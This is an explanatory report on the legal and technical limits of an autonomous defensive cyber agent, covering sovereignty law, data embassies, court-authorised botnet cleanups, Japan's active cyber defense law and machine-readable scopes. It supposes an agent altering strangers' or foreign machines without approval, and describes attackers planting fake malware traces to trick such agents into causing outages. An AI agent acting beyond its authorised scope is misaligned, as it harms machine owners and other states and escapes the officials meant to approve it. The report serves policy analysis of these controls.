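Governments disagree about whether a remote operation can violate sovereignty, a state's supreme authority within its territory. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, accepted sovereignty as a general principle but denied that it creates a separate ban on entering another state's networks. France and the Netherlands took the opposite position in 2019. NATO's 2020 cyber doctrine also treats sovereignty as a rule in its own right, though Britain entered a reservation.

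Most governments that have stated a position now side with France and the Netherlands. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, lists Germany, Finland, Switzerland, New Zealand and Iran among them, and names only Britain as expressly holding the other view. A 2017 US Defense Department memorandum resembled the British position, but the United States has since moved away from it.

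States that accept the rule still disagree about how much harm violates it. Most would count physical damage or injury as a violation. Schmitt reports that the prevailing view also covers a permanent loss of function and damage that forces the owner to replace parts. France goes further and includes "any effects produced on French territory by digital means" by another state. New Zealand doesn't count every intrusion, or even every effect, as a violation.

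If the ministry's agent disabled the command server for one night and the server worked again in the morning, Britain would see no breach, because the agent neither coerced anyone nor used force. France probably would see one if the server were on its territory, but New Zealand might not. An official who approved the action would face the same uncertainty as the agent.

A state can also violate sovereignty without causing damage, by taking over another government's function, such as policing. An agent that broke into a foreign server to gather evidence against criminals would be doing police work that only the territorial state may do or permit. Yet Haataja finds that few states would object to an agent that traced an attack into another country to collect intelligence, since espionage is generally lawful under international law. The two agents could run identical commands, and the legal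 difference would be how the government intended to use the files.

### Effects that nobody intended

The lawyers Schmitt and Haataja do not think autonomy requires new rules. Both treat an agent as a tool of the state that deploys it and judge an operation mainly by its effects. An agent makes those effects harder to predict, which makes a breach more likely but does not change what counts as one.

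An operation can violate sovereignty through an unintended effect, because the violation does not depend on intent. In one of Schmitt's examples, a state sends an autonomous program to map a foreign system without intending harm, but the program damages the system. Mapping alone would generally have been lawful, but the damage, if serious enough, makes the operation a breach.

Intervention requires intent, since a state can't coerce another by accident. Haataja illustrates this with an imagined version of Stuxnet that devises its own methods. The real program damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant and spread harmlessly to computers elsewhere. If the imagined version also wrecked equipment in a third country, its makers would have violated that country's sovereignty, and perhaps the ban on the use of force. But they would not have intervened in that country's affairs,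 because they were trying to coerce only Iran.

A state's response to another state's attack may spread to a third state and permanently disable equipment there. The responding state is responsible if it should have foreseen this, but the law is unsettled if it had good grounds to expect no spread. Schmitt would hold it responsible even then, because otherwise the third state would bear the loss with no right to compensation. He argues that a state that keeps less control over an operation should carry more of the risk.

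Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, is more lenient toward states under attack. He focuses on proportionality, the requirement that a response not be excessive in relation to the injury. He argues that a state that had to match an attack exactly would tend to respond too weakly, so it should have some leeway for effects that go modestly further. He takes no side on whether sovereignty is a rule.

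His precedent is a 1978 arbitration. After France refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris, the United States threatened to stop all Air France flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted the threat even though it covered more traffic than the French measure, because a state can judge proportionality only approximately.

Margulies would grant the leeway only to states that had taken four feasible precautions:

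- reconnaissance of the adversary's network before any attack;
- coordination, in which several models or sensors check each other's conclusions;
- repair of collateral damage, for example by supplying a software fix;
- independent review of the agent's mistakes.

Parts of this proposal describe what the law should become, and Margulies concedes that the duty to repair departs furthest from current law. A third state that had lost equipment would also have little reason to accept that the sender's careful preparation made up for the loss, so Schmitt's rule is safer for a government to plan by. Margulies would also require a state to place reconnaissance software in foreign networks ahead of time, if feasible, so a precaution meant to make the agent safer would itself cross the boundary of the state's own networks.

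International law excuses some acts that would otherwise be breaches, but these exceptions offer the ministry's agent little help. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state commits to make another state stop breaking the law. It must be proportionate and should be temporary and reversible. The victim must also attribute the attack to a state, but the ministry doesn't know who attacked it.

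A state can plead necessity without attribution, even against an uninvolved country. But the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm the other country's essential interests. An attack that was about to shut down a national power grid might qualify, but the theft of one official's mail and the deletion of a backup probably would not.

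Haataja worries more about automatic counterattacks than about planned offensive operations, because planners usually know the target and the likely effects in advance. To claim self-defense, an agent would have to decide whether an armed attack had occurred, which state was behind it, and whether peaceful means would fail. Haataja considers some of these judgments too political to program. Models have improved greatly since he wrote, and one might now estimate the damage better than a tired official. But treating an incident as an armed attack is still a political decision that belongs to a government.

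### Where the line and the border disagree

Limiting an agent to the state's own networks is a test of whose system the agent changes, while the law of sovereignty depends mainly on where the effects occur. Combining ownership and location gives four cases.

| | On home territory | On foreign territory |
|---|---|---|
| The state's own network | A login server in the ministry's basement. The line lets the agent act alone, and no other state has grounds to object. | The ministry's backup. The line lets the agent act alone, but another state has authority over the place. |
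| Someone else's network | The 90 hijacked domestic routers. The line requires approval, although no other state's territory is affected. | The attacker's command server. The line requires approval, and the action may be unlawful even with it. |

The network boundary and international law give the same result for the login server and the command server. For the domestic routers, the boundary is stricter than international law, because no other state could object, only the routers' owners.

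The backup is the more serious mismatch because the network boundary allows more there than the law does. Legal writing on autonomous defense tends to overlook this case. Schmitt calls a defense passive if it operates within the system under attack, as a firewall does, and active if it reaches beyond that system. He reasons that a passive defense can't violate foreign sovereignty because it takes place on the defender's own territory. That is true of the login server, but locking the backup is also passive by his definition, and it takes effect abroad.

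Haataja uses a broader phrase, allowing autonomous defense whose effects stay within a state's own "territory or jurisdiction". His examples include protecting a state's ships and drones in another country's offshore zones. But a coastal state has only limited rights in most of those waters, while a host state has full authority over a data center on its territory. Extending "jurisdiction" to a backup stored there would therefore require some form of agreement from the host.

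### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia has such an agreement. After cyberattacks in 2007 knocked out government, bank and newspaper websites, it began planning to keep copies of its most important records abroad. In June 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg to create what both countries call a data embassy. The site, in Betzdorf, holds Estonia's land, population and business registers and its state gazette, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital Embassies Get a Global Rulebook in WEF and Bain White Paper*.

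The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put Luxembourg's treaty with Estonia before parliament, contains the treaty's full text. Luxembourg leases Estonia space in a data center and promises that no official will enter it without Estonia's approval, which the treaty presumes in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg's authorities may not search or seize the contents, and the equipment Estonia owns there is immune from legal process. The treaty classes the stored data as Estonian state archives, which are also inviolable.

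The treaty transfers no territory, and Luxembourg's law continues to apply where international and European law leave gaps. Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, overstated the deal when he summarized it for Euronews (2019) as "our territory, our jurisdiction". The memorandum that accompanies the bill says the site is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it, although the protections are largely based on the convention.

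There is a strong case for letting an Estonian defensive agent act alone on these servers. Estonia owns them, its Information System Authority is responsible for their security, and Luxembourg has consented in writing to the whole arrangement. If the agent disconnected an infected server, it would be changing Estonian property in a room that Luxembourg's police may not enter. The servers meet three of the four criteria for a state's own system, all except location.

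The agent's freedom would not extend beyond that room. The treaty forbids any use of the premises that is incompatible with hosting Estonia's data and systems or with international law, so an agent that used the servers to attack a command server elsewhere would probably violate the treaty. Luxembourg remains responsible for the surrounding building, its shared equipment, and physical protection against intruders.

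The treaty protects the servers from a search by Luxembourg's police, but it binds only Estonia and Luxembourg. If a third state disabled the Estonian registers in Luxembourg, it would impede Estonia's government, but Schmitt considers it unsettled whether it would violate Estonia's sovereignty. Luxembourg could complain of effects on its own territory if they were serious enough.

*Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) questions how independent even this arrangement is, since Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia all helped with the technology. The warning about dependence on suppliers is fair, but a company that sells equipment to a state has less power over the state afterward than a cloud provider has over a tenant.

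### Ukraine's move to foreign clouds

Ukraine had no time for a treaty of this kind. Its law had required certain government data to stay on servers inside the country, but about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, parliament allowed the data to move to the cloud. Amazon and Microsoft then helped ministries copy their records to data centers elsewhere in Europe. In a June 2022 report on the war, Microsoft described an early Russian missile strike on a government data center and credited the move to the cloud with keeping the state's systems running.

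Estonia and Luxembourg took seven months to go from a first memorandum to a signed treaty, and expected to open the site about half a year later. Ukraine instead relied mainly on companies' terms of service and the goodwill of friendly governments. Ukrainian officials still ran the registers and citizens still depended on them, so in practice they remained Ukrainian. A rule that counted only servers on home territory as the state's own would have excluded the copies most likely to survive the war.

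Ukraine's experience is weaker evidence about the legal limits, because the host governments supported Ukraine and had no reason to object to anything it did with its own data. A less friendly host government could have ordered the companies to freeze Ukraine's accounts, and Ukraine would have had no treaty to invoke.

### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

The United States has already had to choose between location and control, though for searches rather than defense. In December 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft kept the emails in Dublin. Its staff could retrieve them from the United States, but the company refused, arguing that an American warrant had no force over data stored abroad.

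The government argued that the search would take place in the United States, where Microsoft would hand over the emails. A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and the case went to the Supreme Court. Ireland said in a brief to the Court that it had not given up its sovereignty and would consider a request under its legal assistance treaty with the United States.

Congress ended the dispute in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, before the Supreme Court could rule. The act requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid order, wherever the data is stored. Investigators obtained a new warrant, and the Court declared the old case moot.

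Other governments still object to this result. On November 23, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio instructed US diplomats to counter foreign concerns about the CLOUD Act, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026). If the ministry's provider is American, US authorities could demand the backup from the company, while the host state's courts could exercise jurisdiction over the disks. Encrypting the backup with keys that only the ministry holds would make it unreadable to both.

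The act gives limited support to a credentials test for defensive agents. It shows that a state can base a legal rule on control, and that courts and companies can apply it. But the rule concerns the provider's control, and the provider receives the order and copies the data itself. The act doesn't authorize a government to enter a foreign server, lock files on it or erase them. Copying also leaves the original data unchanged, so the host state has weaker grounds to object than if an agent had changed something on the server.

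### New hosts for other states' data

Interest in data embassies has grown since then. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 to attract foreign governments' data, and Monaco opened a data embassy in Luxembourg in 2021. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let other countries keep data there under their own jurisdictions. The draft would treat data embassies as part of the guest country's territory, according to the law firm Ashurst's *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move*. That is a broader promise than Luxembourg made to Estonia.

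India and the United Arab Emirates agreed in January 2026 to explore digital embassies, according to *WHAT IS A DIGITAL EMBASSY?*, from the Indian exam-preparation site Lukmaan IAS. Two months later, drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in the region and halted airports and a stock market. A legal promise of inviolability does not protect servers from physical attack, so a government that moves its records abroad takes on the host's military risks along with its protection.

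Nighat regards many of these projects as sovereignty in name only. Each needs its own treaty because no standard model exists, and each depends on the host's stability and on the companies that run the equipment. The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa is more optimistic. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), she argues that a state can exercise digital sovereignty effectively outside its territory if it combines suitable treaties and technology.

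Their disagreement matters less for a defensive agent than for a government in exile. The agent's limits depend on which actions the host state has accepted, and a promise not to search a room doesn't specify those actions. A new treaty could list them. For example, it could let the guest state disconnect its own servers at any time, but require it to give notice before doing anything that might interrupt the building's shared network.

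### What the agent may do to the ministry's backup

If the ministry's country has no data embassy treaty with the state hosting the backup, the agent's powers depend on the particular action.

| Action | Who else it could affect | May the agent do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the files against deletion for an hour | Hardly anyone | Yes, if the ministry authorized it in advance |
| Block all access to the backup except through an emergency account | Staff who are restoring lost mail | Yes, on the same condition |
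| Wipe the ministry's files | Everyone who needs the records, and investigators who need the evidence | No |
| Disconnect or wipe the physical server | The provider and its other customers | No, and a ministry official can't authorize it either |

Locking the files or blocking access changes only the ministry's own data and settings, using commands the provider offers to every customer. The host state allows the company to serve foreign customers, so it has in effect accepted that they will manage their files from abroad. Read literally, France's statement on sovereignty would still cover a foreign ministry that locked its own files in a Paris data center. Haataja more plausibly reads the French position as being about unauthorized entry, and a customer using its own account is authorized.

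The physical server is in the layers the provider controls, where neither the agent nor the official has any authority, so the agent would have to ask the provider to disconnect it. If the agent broke in and permanently disabled the server, the damage would, on the prevailing view, violate the host state's sovereignty, even if the agent had only meant to isolate one customer's files.

Wiping the files is probably not a violation of sovereignty, since the ministry would be deleting its own data, but the decision is a bad one to leave to software. The attacker is already trying to destroy the backup, so an agent that wiped it to stop the attacker from getting it would cause the loss the attacker wants. The host state's police might also be investigating the intrusion as a crime on their territory, and a court there could have ordered the provider to preserve the files, which the agent might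 not know.

The ministry could also make its backup permanently unreadable without sending any command abroad. If it had encrypted the files and kept the only key on a server in its own basement, the agent could delete the key. The deletion would happen on home territory and on the state's own network, so it would satisfy both the own-network line and a strict territorial rule. Deleting the key would have the same result as wiping the disks and should need the same approval.

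The agent's permission to block access to the backup should also change if the backup goes into use. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* advises governments to decide in advance when they would switch services to systems held abroad. Once the ministry's 4,000 staff were reading their mail from the backup, blocking it would do as much harm as isolating the original mail system, so the agent would have to wait for the official.

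## Whether hijacked machines may be treated as part of the defense

The ministry owns the files in its backup, which is stored abroad, but nothing on the 400 home routers that carried the attack. An agent that removed the malware from those routers would be changing strangers' property, although most of the owners would probably welcome the help. Several governments have made such changes since 2019, with people choosing the targets and writing the commands. The legal powers they used show how they classify a hijacked machine.

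A hijacked router is often just one of several hijacked machines through which an attacker relays traffic. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office describes this practice in *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), a guide to the country's new cyber defense law. Even if the last machine is in Japan, investigators who trace the connection usually reach another hijacked machine abroad. A defender who strikes the machine an attack appears to come from will therefore usually hit another victim.

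### Government cleanups since 2019

In most of these operations, police sent the malware a command through the same channel its operator had used. The infected machine was already set up to receive commands that way, so police didn't need the owner's password or help.

| Operation | Legal basis | Machines | What the police changed | Where the machines were | Problem or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
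| Retadup, 2019 | A French prosecutor's approval | More than 850,000 | Made the malware delete itself | Mostly Latin America | French officials alone approved changes to mostly foreign machines |
| Emotet, 2021 | German criminal procedure, which critics thought insufficient | Probably tens of thousands | Replaced the malware with a police file that later removed it | Worldwide | Criminals had revived the botnet by November 2021 |
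| Exchange web shells, 2021 | US warrant | Hundreds | Deleted the attackers' backdoors | United States | The flaws that let the attackers in remained |
| KV botnet, announced 2024 | US warrant | Hundreds | Removed the malware and blocked its return | United States | Restarting a router undid the block |
| PlugX, announced 2025 | Nine US warrants | About 4,258 | Made the malware delete itself | United States | Infected USB drives could bring it back |
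| Operation Masquerade, 2026 | US court authorization | Routers in more than 23 states | Restored safe settings and closed the way in | United States | Owners still had to update or replace old routers |

Two other operations in 2026 left victims' devices largely untouched. The United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, and US investigators seized servers and web domains, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Such seizures stop commands from reaching the infected devices but leave the malware on them.

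On August 31, investigators and the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted Sality, a botnet that had been running since 2003. Sality's infected machines passed orders to each other, so there was no single command server to seize. The US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes a "sinkhole", which diverts a botnet's traffic to a server the defenders run. For this type of botnet, defenders usually create a sinkhole by adding their own addresses to the lists that infected machines keep of one another. Sinkholing in this way is a borderline case because it alters a little data on strangers' computers without removing anything. The nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to notify the owners, who must remove the malware themselves.

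On November 12, the US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced an operation that went further. Phillips (2026) reported in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* that the authorities had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers. They blame it for ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims in the United States.

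### Why the US cleanups needed warrants

The Exchange operation targeted web shells that Chinese government hackers had planted on mail servers. A web shell is a small file that lets an outsider control a server through a web page. US agencies published a warning on March 10, 2021, but hundreds of web shells remained on American servers at the end of the month, according to an FBI notice.

In April a court allowed the FBI to copy and remove the web shells from infected Exchange servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*. The FBI sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete only that file. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* reports that the FBI did this without informing the owners or getting their consent, and tried to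 notify them separately.

The servers were on US territory, but they belonged to private organizations. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects private property against unreasonable searches and seizures, and a company doesn't lose that protection when a hacker breaks in. NetSec.news' *FBI Removes Malicious Web Shells from Hundreds of Corporate Exchange Servers* traces the court's power to a 2016 change in Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Before then, judges could normally approve searches only within their own districts. The new rule lets one judge approve searches of hacked computers in five or more districts, which made nationwide cleanups practical.

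The KV botnet shows what such a warrant covers. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese-linked group, built it from outdated routers in American homes and small offices so that its traffic would seem to come from inside the country. Yamaguchi (2025), in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, reconstructs the FBI's plan from its warrant application:

1. The FBI used the botnet's own communications to collect the addresses of infected routers. Clean routers did not respond.
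2. It selected only the routers in the United States.
3. It tested the removal command on Cisco and Netgear routers, which made up most of the botnet, to check that the command left other files alone.
4. It sent the command, then a further one that stopped the router from contacting the attackers or catching the malware again.
5. It told the internet providers, who were to tell their customers.

The FBI asked for 14 days to do this and for 60 days of secrecy so that the attackers could not destroy evidence or modify the botnet in the meantime.

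Operation Masquerade followed a similar plan in April 2026. Russian military intelligence had changed the settings of TP-Link routers so that some users who tried to reach a service such as Outlook landed on a fake version that captured their passwords. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*, the FBI restored the normal settings and closed the security hole the Russians had used. Owners could reverse the FBI's changes with the router's reset button.

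In each case the court approved a type of command for a class of machines, so nobody had to approve the routers one by one. This resembles the domain in SecODD, which combines assets, times and responses, except that a judge sets the limits instead of the organization that runs the agent. Software could send the commands without weakening such a warrant much, as long as the software could not change the commands or add new kinds of targets. Preparing the warrant may take weeks, but the agent could then work through thousands of routers without waiting again.

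Under US practice, as under the own-network limit, a citizen's router is outside the boundary, however close it is to the ministry. The two differ on whose approval is needed. The ministry's official could answer within twenty minutes but would have no power to authorize a search of the 90 domestic routers. Herpig counts these routers as inside because they are on the state's territory, but he also wants a warrant, so the dispute over the boundary makes little practical difference here.

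### Orders from a server in France

Retadup was a worm that infected Windows computers. The Czech antivirus company Avast began watching the worm's operators closely in March 2019 and found a flaw in how infected machines communicated with the command server. Anyone with access to the server could use the flaw to remove the malware. Most of the command servers were in France, so Avast approached the cybercrime unit of the French gendarmerie, which obtained a copy of the server's disk from the hosting company, SecurityWeek reported.

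The police then replaced the command server with a disinfection server. Avast's statement in IBTimes UK's *French police hijack botnet, kill 850,000 malwares remotely* says that when an infected machine contacted the server for commands, the reply made the malware destroy itself. NDTV reported that the unit called the operation a "world-first" and had help from the FBI. Paganini (2019), in *French Police remotely disinfected 850,000 PCs from RETADUP bot*, lists Peru as the country with the most infections, followed by Venezuela and Bolivia.

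The French police could argue that they had changed only one server, in the Paris region, over which they had lawful control. The infected computers contacted the server first, and the malware carried out the deletion. But the police sent the reply in order to change a computer in Peru, and the reply did change it. The own-network limit has to depend on which machine the action changes, because if it depended on where the agent runs, an autonomous agent on a seized server could alter hundreds of thousands of foreign machines without asking anyone.

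The credentials test has the same weakness. By controlling the server, the French police also controlled every computer that took commands from it. A government that defines its own systems as whatever it can lawfully control must therefore exclude machines it can reach only through someone else's malware. Otherwise, seizing a botnet's command server would make the whole botnet part of the state's own networks.

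German police used a slower version of the method against Emotet. In January 2021, police in several countries took over its servers and used its update function to deliver a replacement file. The file connected to a police server instead of the criminals' servers, and in late April it removed the malware. For about three months, computers in many countries ran a program that police had installed without asking the owners.

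The operation also exposed a gap in domestic law. Herpig notes that German law leaves most powers for intrusive emergency measures online with the police of the individual German states. Giving them to the federal police would require changing the constitution. Other governments' silence about Emotet is therefore weak evidence that the federal police had the authority to act, even within Germany.

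By the time of PlugX, defenders were paying more attention to national borders when they disinfected machines. PlugX was spying malware that Chinese hackers had used, and one version kept spreading by USB drive after its operators abandoned its command server. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia bought the server's old address for seven dollars, and infected computers in more than 170 countries began connecting to it. Sekoia could have instructed the malware to delete itself everywhere, but because of the legal risk it left the decision to each country's authorities, an arrangement it called "sovereign disinfection".

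The FBI obtained the first of its nine warrants in August 2024 and cleaned only computers in the United States. The same method could have reached a machine in any country, but each government decided whether to use it on machines in its country. Under Sekoia's arrangement, a national authority could still agree to the cleanup without asking the machines' owners.

### Japan's active cyber defense law

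On May 16, 2025, Japan's parliament passed two acts that let police and the Self-Defense Forces, the country's military, enter computers that attackers are using and disable the attack. An officer may delete a hostile program or change settings to shut the attacker out, or order the machine's administrator to do so.

The police power belongs to specially designated officers, who may use it when an actual or suspected attack could seriously harm life, health or property and the need is urgent. They must first get approval from an independent commission, whose five members the prime minister appoints with the consent of both houses of parliament. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office says that if there is no time to get approval, the officers can act first and promptly notify the commission, which may then issue recommendations.

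Officers need the commission's approval to act on machines in Japan as well as abroad. They must also consult the foreign minister in advance unless they have good reason to believe that the machine is in Japan. The operating guidelines of Japan's National Security Council, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), add a review by that council of senior ministers, which considers an overall response plan whenever the target is abroad or a domestic target affects national security. The guidelines also refer to the legal duty to notify the machine's administrator.

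The law is taking effect in stages, which Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) sets out.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | Reorganization of the central cybersecurity offices |
| April 1, 2026 | The independent commission |
| October 1, 2026 | The power to enter and disable machines, and incident reporting by operators of critical infrastructure |
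| November 23, 2027, at the latest | Government collection and analysis of communications data |

Officers could therefore be disabling attacking machines for more than 13 months without the communications data that should help to find them.

The rule on location sensibly treats a machine as foreign unless there is evidence that it is domestic, so uncertainty adds a check. But 99.4 percent of the attack traffic that Japanese police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses, so most cases will go through the longer procedure. The council's guidelines are meant to save time by having the council consider a plan for a whole campaign of attacks, after which officials assign the individual operations.

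The emergency exception could become important because the government's example of urgent need fits most machines in a working botnet. In the example, which the government gave in parliament and Yamaguchi quotes, malware on a household device has done nothing yet but regularly contacts its command server, so the attacker could use it at any moment. Urgency alone is not enough, since the law also requires a special reason why there was no time to get the commission's approval. The commission must report the number of approvals and after-the-fact notices to parliament, and those figures will show whether the exception has become routine.

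Japan's law doesn't clearly provide for an agent that picks its own targets, because it gives the power to change computers to named officers under a commander. It requires human approval to keep officials from using that power too freely. For communications data, however, the same legislation requires automation. Software must select the technical information relevant to an attack and immediately erase the rest, without any person seeing it, to protect the secrecy of private communications.

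Japan's power to enter and neutralize attack servers is too new to judge by results. It started on October 1, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). Five weeks later, after breaches at dozens of companies and agencies, the government announced an emergency security package, according to SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026). TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) reported that a senior official compared the power to the ability to strike enemy bases. A foreign government that hears this comparison may be slower to accept that Japan is helping when it deletes a file on one of that government's servers.

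### The Welchia worm

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Windows. A week later somebody released another worm, Welchia, to repair other people's computers automatically. It entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. Its author, whom nobody has publicly identified, programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

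To find more computers to repair, each copy of Welchia then sent a stream of test messages to possible addresses, and together the copies overloaded networks. They disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and Air Canada's check-in. In September the worm also forced the State Department to take its visa-checking system offline for several hours.

The repair often improved the individual computer. The damage came mainly from thousands of copies searching at once, which a test on a single machine would not have revealed. No operator could recall the copies, and the worm had no list of machines whose owners wanted it or of networks that could handle the traffic.

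Welchia supports a limit on where repair software may go, but it doesn't show that the limit should be a state's own networks. The Navy's network was a single organization's internal system, and an official repair worm confined to it could have caused the same congestion. Limiting the number of messages and banning self-copying would have prevented much of the harm on any network. Police cleanups avoid self-copying because each infected machine receives its order from a server and does not pass it on.

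### Whether harmless repair needs approval

Supporters of automatic repair can still argue that an agent shouldn't have to ask before doing something harmless. Owners often don't act themselves. Three weeks after the warnings about Exchange, hundreds of web shells were still in place, and more than 85 percent of Retadup's victims had no security software. Contacting 850,000 owners first would have been impractical, and it would have alerted the operators, who could have used their access to install something worse. While a machine stays infected, it can also be used against other people.

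These points justify acting without each owner's consent, at least in urgent cases, but not without anyone's approval. A fire crew can break down the door of an empty house, but a law gives it that power and determines who is responsible for the damage. The commission in Japan and the judge in the United States have a similar role when the owner can't be asked.

An owner may also have good reasons to refuse. A company investigating an intrusion may want to keep the malware as evidence, and a security researcher may have infected a computer deliberately to study the botnet. Some owners would not want their government to access their router, even briefly. This worry is reasonable because cleanups can include searches. In Operation Masquerade, the FBI's commands also collected evidence about the Russian hackers' activity, although the US Department of Justice says they did not collect the content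 of users' communications. Any exemption for repair would have to exclude collecting information.

The risk of damage grows with the number of machines. If a command disables a fraction *p* of the *n* devices that receive it, the expected number of broken devices is

*n* × *p*

A command that breaks one device in a thousand would probably break none of the ministry's 400 routers, since the expected number of failures is 0.4. The same failure rate in an operation as large as the Retadup one would break about 850 computers. Failures also tend to cluster, because devices of the same model run the same software. An average of 0.4 could mean that usually no routers fail but occasionally every router of one model does.

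Testing reduces this risk. Specialists at MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped test and validate the Masquerade operation. An agent that wrote a new removal command during an attack would have to skip that testing or finish it within minutes. Today's models could probably run many of the tests faster than people, but they would still need the right routers, running the right software versions, to test on.

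Making a repair reversible has a drawback too. The block on the KV botnet disappeared when an owner restarted the router, exposing the old weakness again. A permanent change would protect the owner better but would be harder to undo if it went wrong. Removing malware can also create false confidence. The Exchange operation left the servers unpatched, and intruders might still have been elsewhere in the owners' networks. An owner who noticed only that the web shell was gone could have stopped looking too soon.

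The case for automatic repair is therefore strongest when somebody has approved and tested the command in advance. If the routers in the ministry's case carried a known type of malware, a court might already have authorized a tested command for domestic devices, and the agent could send it that night. For the 310 foreign routers, the ministry could pass the addresses to the countries concerned, as Sekoia did. An internet provider that supplies its customers' routers could also get their consent in advance by writing malware removal into their contracts, and then carry it out itself.

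If the malware was new, the agent would have no tested command, even if the ministry's official answered quickly. The agent would have to rely on measures that do not alter the routers, such as blocking their access to the mail.

### False origins

To clean up a hijacked machine, a defender needs to know only that it is infected, not who the attacker is. Misdirection is more dangerous when an agent also tries to punish or disable the source of the attack.

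In 2024 the US Department of Justice described how Russian military intelligence had repurposed a botnet created by ordinary criminals. The criminals had installed malware called Moobot on routers that still had their default passwords. The Russians then used Moobot to add their own files and turn the routers into a worldwide spying network. An agent that recognized Moobot might have wrongly concluded that criminals were behind the attack. Removing the malware would have helped the routers' owners either way, but a response aimed at the criminals would have missed the Russian government.

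A single botnet can contain machines in the defender's own country, an allied country and an uninvolved one. Herpig acknowledges that his ranking of operational spaces depends on correct attribution and may change during an operation if investigators discover a false flag, a deliberate attempt to blame someone else. Yamaguchi sees a similar danger for Japan's operators, who may have to decide whether a foreign government was responsible before they can choose a legal justification.

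It can be hard to hit a target without also affecting the owner of an infected machine. A command server may be a hijacked computer or a rented one that holds other customers' files. Yamaguchi cites a US operation against Islamic State propaganda stored on servers that also held civilians' data. To get approval, the planners had to show that they could hit only the group's data.

Attackers could also exploit the repair. If they knew that an agent deleted any file with a certain name, they could give that name to a file that a hospital's computer needed. They could make a clean machine imitate an infected one, or plant traces of known malware on a company's servers so that the agent caused an outage. The attacker would only need to deceive the defender, because the defender's agent would already have the access needed to do the damage.

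Some commands are safer against such tricks than others. The Retadup malware itself carried out the server's command to delete it, so the command would have done nothing on a computer without the malware. Resetting a router's address settings, as the FBI did in Masquerade, changes the device whether or not it is infected, and could erase settings the owner of a clean router had chosen. An agent with permission to repair strangers' machines should therefore prefer commands that do nothing on healthy ones.

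## Whether an agent can tell which side of the line it is on

An agent has to recognize its government's machines during an attack, whichever machines the government counts as its own. A technician can read the label on a server or phone a colleague, but the agent has only addresses, names, account numbers and log entries, and it depends on people having recorded which of these belong to the state. An agent's scope is the set of systems it is authorized to touch and actions it is authorized to take. The agent can apply the own-network line only if somebody can write it down as a scope that software can check.

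### Describing a scope to a machine

| Method | What the agent checks | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Address list | Whether the machine's address is on the list | The provider has since given the address to another customer |
| Domain names | Whether the machine's name ends in the state's own domain | The name leads to a server that many organizations share |
| Cloud account labels | Whether the machine carries the ministry's tag or sits in its account | An employee forgot the tag or copied it onto a supplier's machine |
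| Asset inventory | Whether the machine appears in the state's register | Nobody registered the machine, or nobody removed it after its sale |
| Credentials | Whether the agent's account can change the machine | The account has powers that nobody meant it to have |
| Written instructions | Whether the action fits the orders | The orders don't mention the case |

If an outdated entry makes someone else's machine look like the ministry's, the agent may change it without asking. The agent waits for an approval it doesn't need if a missing entry makes the ministry's own machine look like someone else's.

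Address lists are easy to check but quickly go out of date. Suppose the ministry gives up a rented virtual machine on Friday, and on Monday the provider assigns its address to a bakery's online shop. Until someone edits the list, the agent will treat the shop as ministry property. An expiry date on each entry would limit this error. Listing a whole block of addresses is riskier, because a cloud provider often rents neighboring addresses to unrelated customers.

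Contracts tend to use domain names because they last longer than addresses, but network traffic travels by address. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses the example of a letter that lets an agent test all the subdomains of a client's website, meaning every name that ends in the client's own. Before a monitoring program can enforce this, an engineer has to turn it into a rule about addresses and ports (the numbers that direct traffic to a particular program on a machine). A subdomain may lead to a hosting company's server that holds hundreds of other organizations' sites at the same address, and an hour later it may lead to a different address. The paper's formal contract also has no separate term for time, so it could not express a permission that ends on Friday.

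Agents also find machines that nobody listed, for example when a website redirects them to another host. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes a separate model to estimate the probability that each newly found system is in scope. If the scope covers every subdomain except the staging site (a copy used for testing), a machine named "internal-staging" might score 0.55, and a human would decide whether it is in scope. A government using such a score could choose how much doubt to accept.

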